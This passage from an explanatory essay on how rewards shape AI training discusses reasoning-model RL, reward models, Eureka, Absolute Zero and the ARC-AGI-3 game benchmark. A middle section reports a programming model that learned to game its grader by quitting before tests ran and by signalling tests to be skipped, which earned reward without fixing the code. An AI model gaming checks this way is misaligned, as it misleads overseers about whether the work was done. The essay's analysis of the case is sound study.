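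The later choices mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening word but used the base model's most likely token at each disagreement, the score was 14.7%, well below the 18.4% reached with the trained model's choices. The trained model's choices were therefore better, not just more decisive. Neither adding words such as "wait" by fixed rules nor making the base model favour whole answers to which it already gave a high probability reproduced the benefit. Reward had taught the model which of its less likely continuations to choose, and where, which counts against the simplest version of the selection view, in which reward just makes a model write its most probable solutions more often.

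The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of them, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be a side effect of current training methods rather than an unavoidable result of making a model more accurate.

### What would count as creating an ability

By the strictest standard, reward never creates an ability, because a base model already gives every possible text, including every solution, some probability, however small. By the loosest standard, any rise in a test score counts as a new ability, so Qwen gained one even from rewards assigned at random.

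*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* offers a standard between these, by which an ability is new if the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. The number has to be stated, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will probably fail in all of 1,000 attempts but almost certainly succeed at least once in ten million. The experiments on Qwen suggest that the problems should also be ones the model can't have seen, that a prompt with a few examples should not produce the same gain, and that the gain should disappear when the rewards are random. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends the comparison with random rewards as a routine control.

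The models that Yue and colleagues tested fail this standard, while *ProRL* reports tasks that meet the standard's main condition. These results are compatible because the training differed in length and range of tasks. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results meet the conditions about unseen problems and random rewards, but with only 16 attempts. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of what long reward training does to the largest models.

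The amount of information DeepSeek-R1-Zero got from pretraining and from reward training can be roughly estimated. Reward training used 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Each answer got two yes-or-no verdicts, on accuracy and format, so the rewards supplied at most 10.6 million bits. If each of the 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining supplied only one bit, pretraining supplied over a million times more information. That ratio is much larger than the forty bits to two in the example of the rat in the maze.

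But those two bits doubled the rat's score, and reward multiplied the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the AIME by five. The contributions of the base model and the reward can't be added up as shares of the final score, because each depends on the other. The base model alone solved 15.6% of the problems, but the same rewards would have left a network with random weights at zero, since no group of 16 answers would ever have contained a right one.

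## Who writes the tasks and rewards for AI systems, 2023 to 2026

People wrote the questions that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on and the programs that checked its answers. Training a model to repair software or do office work takes more than questions and an answer key, so companies build training environments. An environment consists of tools the model can use, tasks to carry out, and a grader that turns the result into a reward.

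Suppose a company wants a model to repair software. An engineer copies a program with a known bug onto an isolated computer. She gives the model commands for reading files, changing them and running the program, and an instruction such as "Dates in February come out wrong." The grader runs tests on the repaired program, and the model gets a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The state is still the text so far, which now includes whatever the commands return. The actions are still tokens, some of which spell out commands. The engineer therefore spends little effort on states and actions. Most of her work is finding bugs and writing tests, which she has to repeat for every new task.

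The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets tests of machine intelligence, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field, provided the base model knows enough about the field and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. Such checks are expensive to build, so the Foundation expects companies to build them first where they pay best.

Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks for GDPx. The research firm SemiAnalysis published this test of long professional tasks in November 2026. The best model completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, where answers are hard to check exactly, but all except one also scored zero in finance, where many answers are numbers.

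For much of what people want from a model, such as a polite letter or a clear summary, nobody can write a test. Engineers then show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. The usual method gives each answer a number r and assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

People should prefer A 88% of the time if A's number is 3 and B's is 1, and half the time if the numbers are equal. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The language model then learns with r as its reward.

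Premack measured what a rat did when it was free to choose, so he didn't have to decide what was rewarding for it. A reward model is similarly trained on people's choices, so the designer no longer has to define a good letter, but she still has to decide whom to ask and what to tell them to look for. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors made the comparisons, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. The model therefore learned an average of these contractors' tastes, which OpenAI's instructions had shaped.

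### A program that skipped its own tests

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported that a reasoning model they were training on programming tasks much like the one about February had learned to exploit flaws in the grader without repairing the code. It wrote programs that quit before all the tests had run, which the grader counted as a success. It also learned to raise a signal that tells Python's testing software to skip a test.

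The learning rule could not distinguish these tricks from real repairs. If the model writes 16 answers to a problem, of which three are real repairs and one quits early, DeepSeek's formula gives each of those four the same push of 1.73. But a real repair helps with one kind of bug, while quitting early works on all of them, including those too hard for the model to fix honestly. On these harder problems, quitting early is the only success among 16 answers, so it gets a push of 3.87.

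Baker and colleagues wanted working programs, but their grader rewarded reports of success. An engineer can fix a flaw like this only after she notices it. Interconnects' *Clarifying RL* recommends treating every reward function as a slightly incorrect version of what the designer wants, which seems a sensible default.

People respond to rewards in much the same way. The ARC Prize Foundation paid members of the public a fixed fee to try unfamiliar computer games, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few participants rushed through with little effort, often abandoning hard games to try more of the easy ones. The Foundation excluded their sessions and thought they had misinterpreted the incentives, although they may have correctly understood that skipping hard games would earn them more.

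### Reward code from a language model

Engineers can also have a language model write the rewards. *Eureka* (2023) uses GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots learning to walk, open doors or handle objects. The procedure starts with a written description of the task, the source code of the simulated world, and a fitness function F that scores finished behaviour.

GPT-4 writes several reward functions as code. A separate learner trains with each one, and F scores how well the trained robot does the task. The procedure adds the best reward function and an account of how its training went to the prompt, and GPT-4 writes a new batch. In the main experiments, GPT-4 wrote 16 functions in each of five rounds, or 80 in all.

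On 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, these rewards did better than human experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The experts' rewards had not gone through the same search, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from better ideas and how much from 80 scored attempts, though the difference may not matter to a company that needs a reward.

Singh, Lewis and Barto had searched for rewards in the same way, but with 54,000 candidates, after narrowing the search by hand. Eureka needs far fewer because pretraining narrows the search. Its language model was pretrained on a great deal of code and physics, so its first guesses already include relevant quantities, such as the distance between a hand and a door handle.

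People who have already written F still need a reward function, because F often gives no signal until the robot has nearly succeeded. For example, a score that counts how many times a robot hand spins a pen stays at zero while the hand is learning not to drop it. The reward function has to reward the steps on the way. In DreamerV3's Minecraft task, using Eureka would be like automating the rewards for the milestones while people still chose the diamond as the goal.

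People also chose the robot's body, the simulator and the quantities the simulator tracks. If F leaves out something they care about, the search doesn't account for it either. Sony's racing car, which followed its opponent and never overtook, would have scored well on an F that measured only progress around the track.

### Puzzles that a model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model makes up the tasks as well. They are all puzzles about short computer programs, and each involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 3, so that 4 gives 11. The model can leave out any one of the three:

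| Type of puzzle | What the solver sees | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and 4 | 11 |
| Abduction | The program and 11 | An input that gives 11 |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a description | A program that produces them |

For deduction and abduction, the model looks at some earlier puzzles and writes a new program with an input. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description. A code executor then tests the proposal and rejects programs that contain errors, use forbidden operations or give different outputs on different runs. If a program passes, its output becomes the answer key. The same model then tries to solve the puzzle, and the executor checks the answer.

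The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. For the proposer, let s be the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds. The proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if s is above 0, and r = 0 if s is 0

With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns a reward of 0.875, one solved seven times earns 0.125, and one never solved earns nothing. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles the solver can only just solve, and these have to get harder as the solver improves. This addresses a problem with DeepSeek's procedure, which learns nothing from a question when all 16 answers are wrong. It also resembles how some agents that set their own goals pick the one on which they are improving fastest.

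After this training, the model did better overall at programming and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. "Zero" in the title means that it trained on no such problems, though it had already been pretrained on text that people wrote. Still, the result is good evidence that people don't have to write the exercises, as long as a machine can check the answers.

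The executor and the formula also determine in advance which tasks the model can set itself and how they are rewarded. Every task has to be a question about what a program does, because that is all the executor can check. It can't check whether a program is useful, so the model can't set itself the task of writing a useful one. The proposer's reward depends only on difficulty. A puzzle that only multiplies two long numbers earns 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, and so does an equally difficult puzzle that would teach the solver something.

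### Rewards from the user's own life

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who had both worked on "reward is enough", proposed another alternative to hand-written rewards in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They contrast grounded rewards, which come from what happens when an answer is tried, with a person's judgment of the answer beforehand. A reward model fitted to comparisons can only give high rewards to plans that look good to people, while a system based on results can reward a plan that looks odd but works. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a critical reply to the essay, gives the example of a health agent that observes whether its user's sleep has improved.

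There are too many measurements in the world to use them all as rewards, so Silver and Sutton let the user guide the choice. The user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter. A neural network then computes a single reward from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and the agent learns to increase that reward. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that its rewards lead to more satisfaction.

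Suppose the reward starts as one point per thousand steps plus one point per hour of sleep. A walk at five in the morning adds 3,000 steps and takes away an hour of sleep, a net gain of 2 points, so the agent recommends it. After a week the user complains of exhaustion. The network raises the weight on sleep to 4, the walk now scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the agent stops recommending it. A small amount of human judgment can therefore steer a lot of learning, because a few complaints change how the agent evaluates every later day.

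Silver and Sutton proposed this without running an experiment. Under their proposal, the designer no longer has to know what fitness means to each user, but somebody still decides which measurements the network receives. If nothing measures the user's sore knee, the network can't give it any weight. The user also becomes part of the environment. Interconnects points out the same oddity in news feeds. If the feed is the agent, its environment is a crowd of people who keep changing, partly because of what it shows them. An agent that learns from a user's satisfaction could raise it by improving the user's health or by getting them to expect less.

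*Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts that feedback from the world can correct errors that imitation can't. But it objects that reward is only one part of experience, and that people learn much of what they know from others through language. This seems true of the user, who can learn from one sentence by a doctor about training with a fever what might otherwise take several bad weeks to learn.

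### Games without instructions

The systems described so far receive their goal from someone, even if only in a few words. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 short computer games, to find out what an AI system does when nobody tells it the goal. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, the player can see which inputs are available and how many levels it has completed, but it isn't told what the objects are, what the inputs do, or what completes a level.

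One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player first has to find out which coloured cells represent it, which keys move it and what counts as a wall. Then it has to work out what happens when it meets a guard and how the patrols move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, played the game in a setup where it could write and run code. Astra wrote a program to navigate the maze, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen.

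In another game, Astra noted where clicking on the screen lengthened, shortened or rotated certain coloured parts, and planned in steps such as "extend8 to3". Each step stands for a series of clicks, so it works like what Sutton, Precup and Singh call an option. Nobody had given Astra "patrol" as part of the state or "extend" as an action.

The model's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical successful person meeting the level for the first time. If the person needs *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the score is (*h*/*a*)², up to a limit. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

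At the launch in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Foundation's revised paper of April, which compares models with a less exceptional human player, gives Opus 0.50% and Gemini 0.40%. All four scores are close to zero, but the two models ranked in the opposite order under the revised rule.

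The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* put that model at 1.5%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave its successor 30.16% in July. For OpenAI's models, there are two kinds of score, because the result depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model:

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
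|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The scores in the standard column don't all come from the same prompt, since ARC Prize reworded it when testing Opus 4.8 and did not retest the older models. The two figures for Sol are also hard to compare because they probably come from different sets of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8.

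### Memory as a choice of state

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes Sol's low official score to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the older parts of a long session. Neither harness gives the model any information about how to win.

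With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, this is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

As with the rat at the junction, the network and the games are the same, and only what the player can remember has changed. The Standard harness leaves the model to decide what to remember, which is part of choosing its own state, and Astra did this well enough to score 62.7%. In the other harness, engineers had already solved much of that problem, but their solution was meant for any long task, whereas the designer of the rat's maze had to know that the light mattered.

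A memory built for particular games differs from a general-purpose one. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would allow a provider's general settings and rule out any harness that contains knowledge of the test. This rule is reasonable because it lets a system have help with remembering, but not with knowing what to remember.

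### Finding a goal that someone else has set

*ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as one of the abilities it tests. In goal-setting, an agent decides what to aim for from its "own intrinsic drive" and clues in the environment. The games can test the use of clues but not the drive, because a developer wrote each game's winning condition before anyone played it. A player that chose a different goal, such as arranging the patrols in the game tu93 into a pattern, would score nothing.

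The developers also left a lot of clues. The first level of each game serves as a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes completes it. In the game ls20, a random player wins this level once in 355 attempts. The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on members of the public, ten people to a game, and considered a game for the final collection only if at least two of the ten solved all of it. When the Foundation claims that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game met this standard, not that everybody can solve them. The selection also ensures that people can guess every game's goal from the screen. Models also learn from the prompt that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

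A model trained on huge amounts of human text is well placed to guess what a human game designer had in mind. It may also have practised on similar games. The Foundation published 25 of the games, so a company could generate thousands of imitations and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering in its reasoning when nobody had mentioned it. Outsiders can't easily check whether Astra was trained this way. The hidden games are deliberately different from the published ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

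An earlier entry couldn't guess the goal of a game, so its designer had to supply a stand-in. The entry, a small network trained by reinforcement to predict which actions would change the picture, won a preview competition in 2025, before the full launch, with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. Its designer had assumed that changing the picture is usually a step towards winning, and the program then tried actions until something worked. Astra needed no such stand-in, and it forms its guesses in text while it plays instead of learning a game by adjusting its weights to rewards.

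This is strong evidence against the view that a designer must divide up the situation and list the useful actions before a machine can act intelligently. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 supplied a coloured grid and a few unexplained buttons, and Astra worked out the rest. The Foundation did help by choosing a turn-based game on a clean grid to make perception easy. ARC Prize notes that, unlike most of the world, the games have fixed rules and definite endings.

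It counts less against Roitblat's demand that an intelligent agent choose its own goals. But that demand is a strange test of intelligence. A new employee who works out what her job requires without being told has done something clever, even though her employer decided what the job was. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) presents recordings of people thinking aloud while they discover the rules and goals of these games, and their goals were also already set. Astra did most of the intelligent work of formulating the problem, but a developer still decided what counted as winning.

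### Who decides what is worth doing

Outside games, the environment often does not supply the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Yet the company writes that "people still set our research priorities", and people also judge which results to pursue and whether to release a system. By OpenAI's classification, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

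That fraction is weak evidence about what the agents could do. A decision to start a project may take one sentence and the code for it a hundred pages, so planning would be a small share of anybody's output. People also deliberately keep these decisions for themselves, since OpenAI says it wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision. A more telling OpenAI figure is that people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. Somebody had already defined those tasks, but the definition wasn't enough for agents to finish most of them unaided, so part of the formulation took place during the work.

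In *What Midas Forgot*, the writer Erik Larson (2026) restates the oldest form of the objection. He writes that before an agent can maximise reward, "someone has to say what counts as reward", and that the simple framework hides "the entire philosophical problem" at this point. He compares the designer to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that this would include his food and his daughter.

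The comparison with Midas confuses the problem of defining a reward with the problem of choosing the right one. Midas defined his reward clearly but asked for the wrong thing, as did the engineers whose grader rewarded a program for skipping its tests. This second problem is serious, but designers can often make progress on it by trying out a reward and watching what happens. Larson's "someone" is also too strong if it means a person who writes each reward, since GPT-4 wrote Eureka's rewards and nobody wrote the liking for food that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's creatures. In Eureka's case, the word better fits the person who wrote the score that decided which of GPT-4's rewards to keep. Testing his wish in a simulator, as Eureka tests its rewards, would have shown Midas the problem in the first round, provided that his score included being able to eat.
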